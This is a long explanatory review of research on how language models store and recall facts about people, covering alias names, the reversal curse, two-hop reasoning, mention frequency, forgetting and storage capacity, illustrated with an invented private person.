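Much larger models also store facts that they can't always use. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text that led up to it. They counted a fact as recalled if the model could answer all four questions about it correctly without that text, including two reversed questions that required it to name the subject.

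GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to directly recall 26 to 34%. When the models could reason before answering, the failures fell to 11 or 12%. Rare facts were much harder to recall, even when the model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited.

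Rewording the questions made no significant difference. This does not contradict the results with invented people, which came from varying the training text. Facts from Wikipedia probably appear in several forms across the web, so large models may have trained on enough wordings to handle a new question. A fact from a single local news report is less likely to appear in several wordings. The test covers only facts on Wikipedia, so storage rates may be much lower for private people.

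### What the invented people lack

Every invented person has a unique full name. In real text, several people may be called Katrin Hollerbeck, and a lookup that starts from the name's tokens can't separate them without other clues. The same person can also appear under a different name, such as "K. Hollerbeck" in the race results, which gives the model different tokens to start from.

The text is also unusually tidy, with one fact per sentence and one person per biography. The biographies Llama wrote are closer to ordinary prose, but each still describes only one person. A news article such as the one about the polluted stream mixes facts about several people.

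The small models were trained from scratch on almost nothing except biographies, so these experiments don't show what happens when a person is mentioned only a few times among trillions of other tokens. How much a model of a given size can store is a separate question.

Finally, each biography contains all six attributes on one page. Even when researchers shuffle the sentences, a model can learn Forger's birth date and employer from the same short passage, while Hollerbeck's are on two different pages.

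## Joining mentions scattered over many pages

Someone who read all five of Hollerbeck's pages would probably conclude that they concern the same woman, because the surname matches and several pages mention water or the county. During pretraining, a model processes the pages separately, often with billions of tokens between them, so it never compares them this way. Nothing in the text marks which person a name refers to.

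If two pages use exactly the same name, no comparison is needed. The CV ties a birth date to the tokens "Katrin Hollerbeck", and the staff page ties an employer to the same tokens, so a lookup from her name can find both.

The race results are harder to connect because they give only her initial. News articles also tend to use a full name once and then switch to "she" or "the hydrologist". Attention can connect these words to a name earlier in the passage, but developers split long documents into chunks that the model processes independently. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of a Wikipedia article about the American footballer Joshua Patrick Allen, whose second chunk calls him only "Allen". If the article about the polluted stream were split in the middle, the second half might call the discoverer only "she", and training on it would not link the discovery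 to Hollerbeck's name.

### The same fact under two names

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a change of name affects recall. The team took alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who types "Stevland Hardaway Judkins", for example, to the article on Stevie Wonder. They asked about each of 14,672 facts under the usual name (the article title) and at least one alternative, which gave 15,888 pairs of questions. Within a pair, only the name differed.

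These answers come from a Pythia model with 12 billion weights:

| Question | Usual name | Alternative name |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | David Guetta: DJ (right) | Jack Back: actor (wrong) |
| Sport | José García Castro: baseball (wrong) | Pepillo II: soccer (right) |
| City of birth | J. M. Coetzee: Cape Town (right) | J M Coetzee: Cape Town (right) |
| Occupation | Stan Coveleski: baseball player (right) | Stan Covaleski, a misspelling: actor (wrong) |

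In a pilot with different questions, the same model gave one right answer and one wrong answer in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. This understates the effect on facts the model could recall, because the team counted a pair as consistent when both answers were wrong, as they were in nearly half of the pairs. The published counts imply that the model answered 7,106 questions correctly under the usual name and failed on 2,821 of these, about 40%, under the alternative. In only 608 pairs was it wrong under the usual name and right under the alternative.

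The main study covered 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, and none was fully consistent. Alternative names and abbreviations caused the most changes, followed by common errors, then differences in accents, punctuation or capital letters. Initialisms such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially difficult. Long versions of a name worked better, possibly because they keep recognisable parts of the usual one. Larger models were often more consistent, but not in every family or for every kind of name.

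Printing Hollerbeck's name in capitals therefore probably wouldn't harm recall much. "K. Hollerbeck" drops most of the first name, so it is more like an abbreviation. If she married and changed her surname, her new name would have even less in common with the old one.

The team also asked the Pythia model directly whether two names matched, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It answered correctly for 33.4% of the matching pairs and 71.1% of the non-matching pairs. That is an average of 52.2%, and random guessing would average 50%. A model without post-training may handle yes-or-no questions badly, so these scores are weak evidence about what it has stored.

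### Whether mentions under one name help with another

Nishida and colleagues tested whether models store facts separately for each spelling of a name, using ten models whose training text is public. They counted how often each person or thing appeared under any name (entity frequency) and under the exact spelling in the question (surface frequency). Accuracy rose with both, whereas only surface frequency should matter if facts were stored separately for each spelling.

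The two frequencies tend to rise together, so the team also calculated partial correlations, written ρ(X, Y | Z). This is the correlation between X and Y after removing the part of each that a straight-line fit on Z would predict. Here X is the logarithm of one frequency, Y is accuracy and Z is the logarithm of the other frequency. The results for the 12-billion-weight Pythia model were:

| Name in the question | Entity frequency | Surface frequency | Entity, controlling for surface | Surface, controlling for entity |
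|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.244 | 0.197 | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Alternative | 0.196 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.064 |

For questions with the usual name, the frequency of that exact spelling (surface frequency) added nothing beyond the total across all names (entity frequency), but both contributed for questions with alternative names. Mentions under one name therefore seem to help a model answer questions that use another, though the spelling still matters. For alternative names in the largest OLMo 2 model, the partial correlation was higher for surface frequency (0.114) than for entity frequency (0.065).

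All these correlations are weak. Even the highest, 0.244, corresponds to only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. The people in the study also had an advantage over Hollerbeck, because a Wikipedia article often gives someone's names together, such as a stage name and a birth name. No page identifies the K. Hollerbeck who ran ten kilometres as Katrin, and the runner could be a Karl. A model would probably not connect her race time to her other facts, if it stored the time at all.

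### Mentions that a name search misses

Researchers who want to count someone's mentions face a similar problem. Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 small models on the untagged text of English Wikipedia. They separately tagged the people, places and other things mentioned in it by combining Wikipedia's hyperlinks with software that matches names to database entries and software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. This produced about 400 million tagged mentions.

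The team then compared the tags with ordinary name searches for 1,000 entities. They took up to 100 chunks per entity from each method and had a language model judge whether each chunk really mentioned the entity. The tags found more correct chunks for 66.3 to 80.4% of entities, depending on the type of search. For 40% of moderately common entities, the tags found at least 20 more correct chunks than the best search did. The gap was only a few chunks for rare entities, but that can be a large share of the chunks that mention them.

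Including nicknames and short forms in the search made the results worse, because a short form like "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal. When searches returned many chunks, the share of correct ones fell to 27% for a case-insensitive search that included these aliases, compared with 84% for an exact search for the full name and over 97% for the tags. The judge gave no credit for a chunk that mentioned someone only as "she", so name searches probably miss more than these comparisons show.

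A search for "Katrin Hollerbeck" would find four of her five pages. Searching for "Hollerbeck" would add the race results, along with pages about her relatives and anyone else with the surname. The tagging method can't separate her pages from theirs because it needs a database entry for each person, and private people seldom have one.

The tags also showed that the number of chunks mentioning both a person and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number mentioning the person alone. So another hundred race results would probably do little to help a model recall Hollerbeck's birth date.

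Explicit names may help too. Among facts that appeared in more than 1,000 chunks, those the model got right had a larger share of chunks that named both the person and the answer. There was no such difference for facts in ten or fewer chunks, where the text used explicit names either way.

### From a description back to a name

Suppose a later article mentions only "the hydrologist who traced the solvent". To connect the article with Hollerbeck, a model would have to recall her name from that description. Models often fail at this even when they can recall the description from the name.

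Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each fact came in 30 wordings, but for the facts used in the test, the name and description always kept the same order. Their results for the largest model were:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
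|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the team gave the description and asked for the name, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training text. The model had apparently not learned the fact in that direction at all, rather than having learned it but struggling to produce it.

This happens because a sentence that begins with Hollerbeck's name and ends with "heather honey" doesn't train the model to predict her name from the honey. The lookup that retrieves facts about a person also starts at the name, so it can't find the name from a fact. The failure disappears if the sentence is in the prompt, because attention can then reach both halves directly.

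Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* found the same failure with invented biographies. The model received all six of a person's attributes and had to give only a first name. Its accuracy was close to zero, even after training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. Accuracy remained close to zero with larger models and 50 times as many people.

Repeating the full name in every sentence didn't help either, presumably because the model could copy the name from the first sentence instead of learning it from the facts that preceded later mentions. Accuracy improved only when some attributes came before the first appearance of the name.

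Real people show a weaker version of the effect. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified the parent 79% of the time. Given those parents, it named the child 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 may have declined some questions about private people, but Llama models without post-training had the same difficulty. This is probably because few pages start with the parent, and most pages about private people's relatives don't start with the relative either.

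Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare. But it depends partly on the training method. Golovneva and colleagues greatly improved results on reversed questions by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which is trained to fill gaps in text, reached about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%.

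Written reasoning can also help a model recall information it can't retrieve directly. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. This works because verse numbers appear online both before and after the verse's text.

How well a model recalls Hollerbeck's prize depends a lot on how a journalist ordered one sentence. "Katrin Hollerbeck won first prize for her heather honey" helps the model recall the prize when given her name, while "First prize for heather honey went to Katrin Hollerbeck" helps it recall her name when given the prize. A famous person's achievements probably appear in both orders in the training data, but hers may appear in only one.

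### Inferring a fact that no page states

Models can sometimes combine many small clues into a fact that appears nowhere in their training text. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five hidden cities, which had labels such as "City 50337" for Paris. The examples never named the hidden cities, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away from them. When asked which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, with no distances in the prompt, the model answered correctly more often than a baseline that swapped the labels.

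This is evidence that training itself can join information from separate documents. The model essentially failed on the city task when it was instead given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and not allowed to reason in writing, so it's unlikely that the fine-tuned model was recalling individual distances and working out the city as it answered.

Inferring Hollerbeck's home county would probably be much harder. The experiment used 5,045 examples for each hidden city, all with the same label and the same kind of clue, but Hollerbeck appears on only two relevant pages, under a different version of her name on each. The researchers also describe the ability as unreliable, particularly in smaller models, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

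### Chaining facts from separate pages

If a user asks when Katrin Hollerbeck was born and what she won a prize for, a model can look up each fact from her name without combining the newspaper with the CV. But to answer "In which year was the winner of the 2016 heather honey prize born?", the model must first identify Hollerbeck from the newspaper item and then find her birth date from the CV.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested such chains in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, first released as *The Two-Hop Curse*. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts in separate documents, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They also trained the models on complete chains for 450 other sets of facts, to teach them the task. The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. But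 they did no better than chance when they had to name the birth city of Russ's spouse without writing out the steps.

The models had some success when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also sometimes join two facts when one came from pretraining. For instance, a Llama model fine-tuned on the favourite programming languages of invented people could sometimes name the creator of a person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts without writing out the steps. It knew about 65% of the second facts, the ones from pretraining, so it answered fewer than a third of the questions for which it knew both facts.

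These findings are consistent with the hidden-city experiment, where thousands of examples all pushed the model towards one answer about one label. In a chain, each fact may appear in only one kind of document, and the model must use the result of one lookup to start another. *Physics of Language Models* found a similar limit when comparing two people. After training on 50,000 people, a model asked whose university subject ranked higher on an arbitrary scale was right 53.9% of the time, barely above guessing, but its accuracy rose to 99.6% when it wrote down both subjects first.

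Two follow-up studies examined why the second lookup fails. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on artificial facts and some complete chains. The model could answer a new chain only if the second fact had already served as the second step of a chain in training. If that fact had only appeared alone, longer training did not help. The early layers identified the intermediate item correctly, but the later layers had learned only to output an answer, not to use one item to look up another. Running the same layers twice largely solved the problem.

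Successful chains also required the model to represent the intermediate item consistently. The researchers took the model's representation of an item from one fact and inserted it into a chain that reached the same item through another fact. As training went on, these swaps left the answer unchanged more often, and accuracy on new chains rose. For the honey question, the newspaper item and the CV would have to lead to nearly the same representation of Hollerbeck. A model has little opportunity to develop such a representation from a few mentions under different spellings.

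*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports a related problem in existing models with 7 to 8 billion weights. After fine-tuning on a statement that a person is now a citizen of Japan, a model could name the person's new country but might still give the head of state of the old one. Models answered about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54% for questions that combined facts they had learned before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had taught them to output "Japan", but the middle layers, where the lookup of the head of state begins, still represented the old country. Training those layers to represent the new country raised accuracy to between 62 and 71%.

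That remedy relies on the model already having a good representation of the intermediate item, such as Japan. In the honey question the intermediate item is Hollerbeck, and the model may have stored almost nothing about her. A chatbot that reasons in writing could avoid the hidden second lookup by naming the prize winner first and then recalling her birth date. It would still have to recall her name from the prize, and whether it can may depend on the order of words in a single newspaper article.

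## Counting mentions: how recall depends on how often a person appears

To estimate how many mentions a model needs to recall a fact about a person, researchers can count the mentions in its training text and then test the model. The estimate depends on whether they count every page that names the person or only those that state the fact, since a page can name someone without giving their birth date.

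### Documents that contain both subject and answer

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), an early large study, counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The team ran tagging software over 2.1 terabytes of training text for about three weeks and matched the tags to two large sets of factual questions.

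The count includes documents that don't answer the question, because a page can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. When the team read 300 of the matching documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

Accuracy rose with the number of matching documents in every model tested. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of questions that had about 10 matching documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining 10 points takes 90 more documents when starting from 10 and 9,000 more when starting from 1,000.

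Larger models did better at every mention count. The team estimated from the trend on rare facts that a model might need a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to answer questions about such facts well. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, given how well Gemini 3 Pro recalled rare facts in tests by Calderon and colleagues.

Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether having more matching documents causes higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that matched those questions and trained the model again. This removed about 30% of C4, because famous pairs appear together on so many pages. The retrained model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents. The deletion made little difference on questions with few, which both models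 answered poorly.

The retrained model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall, but probably not by enough to explain the large drops in accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that recall of common facts depends on the documents that contain them. It is much weaker evidence about rare facts, because the original model's accuracy on them was already low and could not fall much.

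### The birthday test

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for people's birthdays. They took names from a dataset of Wikipedia biographies and counted how often each appeared in a sample of C4 containing about 3.6 billion words. They then formed four groups of 100 people, with these numbers of mentions:

- 2,000 or more
- 200 to 1,999
- 20 to 199
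- 5 to 19

GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most-mentioned group and 23% of the least-mentioned group. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 99% and 9%. Accuracy in the two middle groups lay between these extremes, but the paper plots those results without giving exact numbers.

The groups had matching birth dates (the eighteenth person in each, for example, was born on 27 September 1972), so a model that tended to produce certain dates would have had no advantage in one group over another. The team also kept only names that led straight to one person on Wikipedia, which reduced the risk of mixing up people who share a name.

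Wikipedia gives a birthday for all 400 people, so the models had probably processed each date at least once. The people differed in how often they were mentioned. Some wrong answers were partly right. GPT-4 gave the birthday of Jacques Hanegraaf, a rarely mentioned name, as 16 November 1960 instead of 14 December 1960.

Both models are old, and current ones would probably get more of these birthdays right. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the names appeared in these two models' training text, but C4 is a reasonable substitute. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts ranked in much the same order by frequency across five text collections, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

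Even the people in the least-mentioned group were far better documented than Hollerbeck. The sample was roughly a thirtieth of C4, so someone with 5 to 19 mentions in it probably has about 150 to 600 in the whole collection, which is closer to what the mayor of a mid-sized town would have. Someone with only five mentions in all of C4 would most likely not appear in the sample.

### Newer counts

Counting sentences that contain both the subject and the answer gives a tighter link between the two than counting whole documents. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models, with 172 to 432 million weights, on English Wikipedia and counted these sentences. To test a fact, they turned each possible answer into a statement and checked which statement the model gave the highest probability.

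The models chose correctly for 26 to 33% of facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and for 79 to 89% of facts with more. The larger version of each design scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than the smaller one on the rarer facts, but had no consistent advantage on the common ones.

The team also fitted a curve to the results:

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here F(x) is the chance of a correct choice when x sentences contain the fact, and a higher α means the model learns more from each sentence. For the best model, α was 0.12, which gives an accuracy of 12% with no sentences, 29% with five, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. The 12% reflects guessing and facts that the count missed. The curve underestimates accuracy on the most common facts, 85% of which this model got right. Choosing from a list is much easier than producing a full birth date.

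In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) went further by checking whether each document actually answers the question. They used nanochat, a family of small open models trained on 97 million educational web documents. For each question, they retrieved the 100 documents that best matched it and kept those that contained the answer. They then used another language model to check the surrounding text and rule out coincidences, such as a page that mentions South Carolina for some other reason.

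The researchers sorted the questions into four groups by the number of supporting documents they found: 1 to 5, 6 to 20, 21 to 50, and 51 or more. In models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion weights, accuracy more than doubled from the group with the fewest documents to the group with the most. On questions for which they found no supporting document, a 1.9-billion-weight model answered 0.8% correctly in one question set and 1.5% in the other.

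Accuracy did not rise this way in the smallest model, with 561 million weights. The researchers suggest that it was too small to memorise the answers. But it scored below 3% even when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so it may have been unable to answer questions. The even smaller models that Christoph and colleagues tested showed a frequency effect when they only had to rank statements.

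Models are also less accurate about rarer subjects in longer answers. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) reports that biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B were much less accurate for rare and very rare people. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports that Llama and Qwen models were roughly twice as accurate on well-known subjects as on rare ones, although its subjects were rivers, disasters and cars rather than people.

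### What remains between mentions

A model can lose part of what it gained from one mention before it processes the next, and a total count doesn't show this loss. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by inserting invented passages, such as one about a government of Mars, into the pretraining of an early OLMo model. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different words, or only once.

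The researchers tracked the log probability, written ℓ, that the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences. Each appearance of a passage produced a quick rise, followed by a decline. They measured the share of the gain that remained t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ(start)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(start))

Here ℓ(start) is the value before the first appearance. The decline followed a simple pattern:

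R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂ / t₁)

The model forgot quickly at first and then more slowly, losing about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

The constant a measures the speed of forgetting. When the test sentences used new wording, a was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.23 after paraphrases in the 7-billion-weight model partway through pretraining. Near the end of pretraining, both were 0.21. Identical copies raised the probability more at first, but the two methods reached similar levels by the end of the experiment.

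So ten copies of Hollerbeck's CV would not necessarily leave a weaker trace than ten rewritten versions. But the copies' trace might be less useful, because varied wording helps a model answer questions from a name alone. These probability measurements did not test that ability.

Forgetting also limits how far mentions can add up. As a simplification, suppose each mention adds a gain g, and a share k of the total survives until the next mention. After many mentions, the total approaches

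g / (1 − k)

If 90% of the accumulated gain survives between one mention and the next, the total can grow to ten times the gain from a single mention, but if only 10% survives, the total never exceeds about 1.1 times that gain.

Chang and colleagues argue that models fail to learn some rare facts because the gap between mentions is too long, so the model loses each gain before the next one arrives. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulates this with 10,000 separate memories, some reinforced far more often than others, which all shrink by 1.5% every 32 updates. Retention at first spread to rarer items, but steady forgetting eventually limited how rare a retained item could be. Each memory was a single number, so the simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't show that language models have the same limit.

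If Hollerbeck's five pages were in a mixture the size of Olmo 3's, they would be more than a trillion tokens apart on average. In the OLMo experiment, the passages were only about 400 million tokens apart. Chang and colleagues estimated the longest useful gap by extending trends from runs of about 2,000 steps, so nobody knows exactly how long it is for a current model. It also depends on how much text the model trains on per step. When they cut that amount to a sixteenth, the longest useful gap became dozens of times shorter in tokens.

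### Early and late mentions

A model can recall one person better than another with the same number of mentions if one person's pages come earlier in training. *Hubble* tested this with 1-billion-weight models trained on 100 billion tokens. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run.

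Recall of a fact also depends on the text the model is trained on afterwards. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on one fact and then on ten others. The model still answered questions about the original fact in 8 to 9% of cases when the later facts were presented as repeated statements, compared with 44 to 48% when they were presented as varied examples. The form of the original fact made little difference.

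In that experiment, the model sometimes still gave the original statement a raised probability after it had stopped answering questions about the fact. Part of what it lost was therefore the ability to retrieve the fact. The training focused on a few facts at a time, so the percentages may not apply to pretraining, where each step mixes text on many subjects.

Some lost recall also returns. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that when models are fine-tuned on new people, their recall of earlier people collapses and then begins to recover. With 500 new people, the recovery began when the model recalled 38% of the new facts. With 125, the collapse was shallower. Testing a model at its lowest point would therefore overstate how permanent the forgetting was.

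Developers can also repeat old text deliberately. *When to Review* (2026) adapts a flashcard schedule to continued pretraining, returning to examples the model has started to predict poorly. This recovered older knowledge that ordinary continued training had lost. The method would help a model recall Hollerbeck only if a developer included her pages among the examples for review.

### Whether frequency stands in for something else

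People with many mentions differ from Hollerbeck in other ways too. Their pages may be better written, and questions about them may be easier. Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to check how hard the questions were. Humans were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. But they had the relevant text in front of them, so their accuracy shows that the rare questions were not harder to understand, but doesn't show whether the facts were equally easy to remember.

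Total mentions may also be partly a proxy for the number of pages that contain the fact itself, as the counts by Gottesman and colleagues suggested. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, counts of either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. In the birthday test, a famous name probably helped partly because more mentions meant more pages with the person's birth date.

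Random assignment can separate frequency from these other differences. *Hubble* inserted biographies of invented people into web text and randomly varied the number of copies. With 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always pick out a missing detail when the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, but it was much less accurate when the prompt gave only a name.

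Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, divided 20,000 invented people into nine comparable groups. The number of times each person's biography appeared in web text doubled from one group to the next, from 1 to 256. Names, facts and sentence templates came from the same sources for every group, so page quality could not explain the results. Their models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as appearances increased from roughly 10 to 100.

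This is strong evidence that frequency itself matters, but 10 to 100 is not a general rule. The model had only about 42 million weights and the biographies made up 7% of its training text, and both can affect how many mentions a model needs. When Lu and Zhang trained with a simulated 4-bit number format, the model needed about 1.5 times as many appearances to reach the same recall, although its average loss on ordinary web text was only 2% higher.

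Models may also learn more from a new mention of someone who already appeared often in their training data. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tracked models as they continued pretraining on updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned or kept an update was how often the subject had appeared in the original pretraining. For rare subjects, gains were small and brief, and the models never learned some of the updates. A new article about a celebrity may therefore add more to a model's knowledge than an equally clear article about Hollerbeck.

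On the real web, these advantages usually occur together. A well-known person's birth date may appear on hundreds of pages, in many wordings and at many points in training, while Hollerbeck's appears on one.

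## Biographies diluted in web text: why rarely mentioned people may not be learned

A model may not learn a biography even if its training text repeats it many times. Researchers showed this in 2025 by training models of several sizes on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of invented people. Each person appeared equally often, so changing the biographies' share of the text changed how often every person appeared.

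When biographies made up less than a critical share of the training text, the models learned almost nothing about anyone. A model with 70 million weights still failed after processing each biography about 3,000 times. Above that share, accuracy rose fast. Similarly, on a given mixture, small models recalled very few of the people, while models above a certain size recalled most of them.

The researchers then dropped almost half of the people but kept the biographies' total share of the text the same. The model now learned many of the people who remained. Removing 45% of the people, for example, gives each of the others 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as many mentions. That can put them over the threshold, so removing people from the training text can increase the number of people the model learns.

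In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) report a similar result with real subjects. They pruned an annotated copy of Wikipedia to reduce the number of facts and make their frequencies more even. A model with 110 million weights trained on the pruned text memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on the full text. Pruning does not help the model learn about people whose facts it removes.

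### Competition for space

Training lowers a model's average prediction error over all its training text, using a limited number of weights. The researchers who ran the mixing experiments compare this to the knapsack problem, in which a bag of fixed size must be packed with the most valuable items. Here, an item might be a rule of grammar, a common phrase or Katrin Hollerbeck's birth date. Its value is the amount by which it lowers the average error, and its size is the number of weights it needs. On this view, the model learns a fact only if doing so lowers the error more than other uses of the same weights would.

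Knowing Hollerbeck's birth date helps a model predict a few tokens on one page, while knowing the usual order of words in a date helps on millions of pages. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) analyses this trade-off in a simplified mathematical setting where single facts and reusable rules share the same limited space. Each fact is a random number, and each rule adds another number to it. With 1,000 facts and 50 rules, there are 50,000 combinations, and each rule applies to 1,000 of them. This shows why a rule can be a better use of limited space than an isolated fact, although the setting doesn't resemble real text.

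The formula for the threshold starts from the way loss on web text falls as models grow:

L(M) = L∞ + A / M^α

Here M is the number of weights, L∞ is the loss that would remain even in an enormous model, and A and α are constants (this α is unrelated to those in earlier formulas). One extra weight therefore lowers the loss by about

αA / M^(α+1)

This gain shrinks as M increases, because a large model has already captured the most useful patterns.

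Now suppose a fact carries b bits of information and appears f times per token of training text. Learning it lowers the average loss by f × b. If the model can store two bits per weight, the fact takes up b/2 weights, and the gain per weight is 2f. Storing the fact is worthwhile once 2f exceeds the gain from using a weight for ordinary web text. The threshold frequency is therefore

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

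Learning a full birth date lowers the loss more than learning the month alone, but it takes up proportionally more space, so the number of bits cancels out.

The theory predicted an exponent, α + 1, of 1.283. The measured slope of the threshold against model size on a log-log plot was 1.152, so the threshold fell slightly more slowly than predicted.

This reasoning also explains why accuracy changed so abruptly. The invented people all appeared equally often and had the same kinds of facts, so storing each of them became worthwhile at the same point. Real people differ enormously in how often they appear, so as models grow, they would cross that threshold a few at a time. Average accuracy could then rise smoothly even if the threshold for each fact were sharp.

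### What a larger model would need

Suppose a model needs 1,000 mentions of a fact to learn it. By the measured slope, a model ten times as large needs 1/10^1.152 of that frequency, or about one fourteenth. In the same training text, 1,000 mentions become about 70:

| Model size | Mentions needed, measured slope | Mentions needed, predicted slope |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 times as large | 70 | 52 |
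| 100 times as large | 5 | 3 |

Hollerbeck has five mentions, but most facts about her appear on only one page. If the measured slope held, reducing the requirement to a single mention would take a model about 400 times as large as the original. The starting figure of 1,000 is only an illustration. The largest model in the experiments had 6.9 billion weights, so nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

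The table also assumes that every model trains on the same text, although developers usually train larger models on more text. If the text grows tenfold and adds no new mentions of the fact, each mention's share of the text falls to a tenth of what it was. The model that is ten times as large then needs about 700 mentions instead of 70. This can remove much of the benefit of a larger model for someone who appears on only a few pages, however much the text grows.

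### How many facts fit in a model

In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much information models can store about people. They generated up to 20 million invented people and trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights on their biographies alone. Leaving aside the name, each person carries about 47.6 bits:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
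| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |

City of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

The researchers measured a model's remaining loss on the names and attribute values, ignoring the wording around them. They compared this loss with the total information in the dataset to calculate how many bits the model had learned. The model's capacity ratio is the number of learned bits divided by the number of weights. A model with 100 million weights that has learned 220 million bits has a ratio of 2.2.

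When each person appeared 1,000 times, the best models for each dataset stored at least 2 bits per weight, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the best models stored at least 1 bit per weight. After fine-tuning, the models could answer questions about most of the people, so they had not merely memorised sentences. Even models without feed-forward networks reached about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 appearances, so attention layers can store facts too.

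Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training left capacity almost unchanged, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per weight. Companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run, and a heavily compressed version may recall fewer facts than the original.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate of capacity, about 3.6 bits per weight, based on models trained on random data, which contains no general patterns to learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of roughly 2 to 4 bits.

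At 2 bits per weight, storing 50 bits about each of the world's eight billion people would take

8,000,000,000 × 50 / 2 = 200 billion weights

At 3.6 bits per weight, storing 50 bits per person would take about 111 billion weights. Models this large already exist. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights. Even on the lower estimate of bits per weight, the 50 bits per person would fill only an eighth of it. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design, so only some of its weights are active for each token, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that this design reduced capacity by a factor of only 1.3 after each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training.

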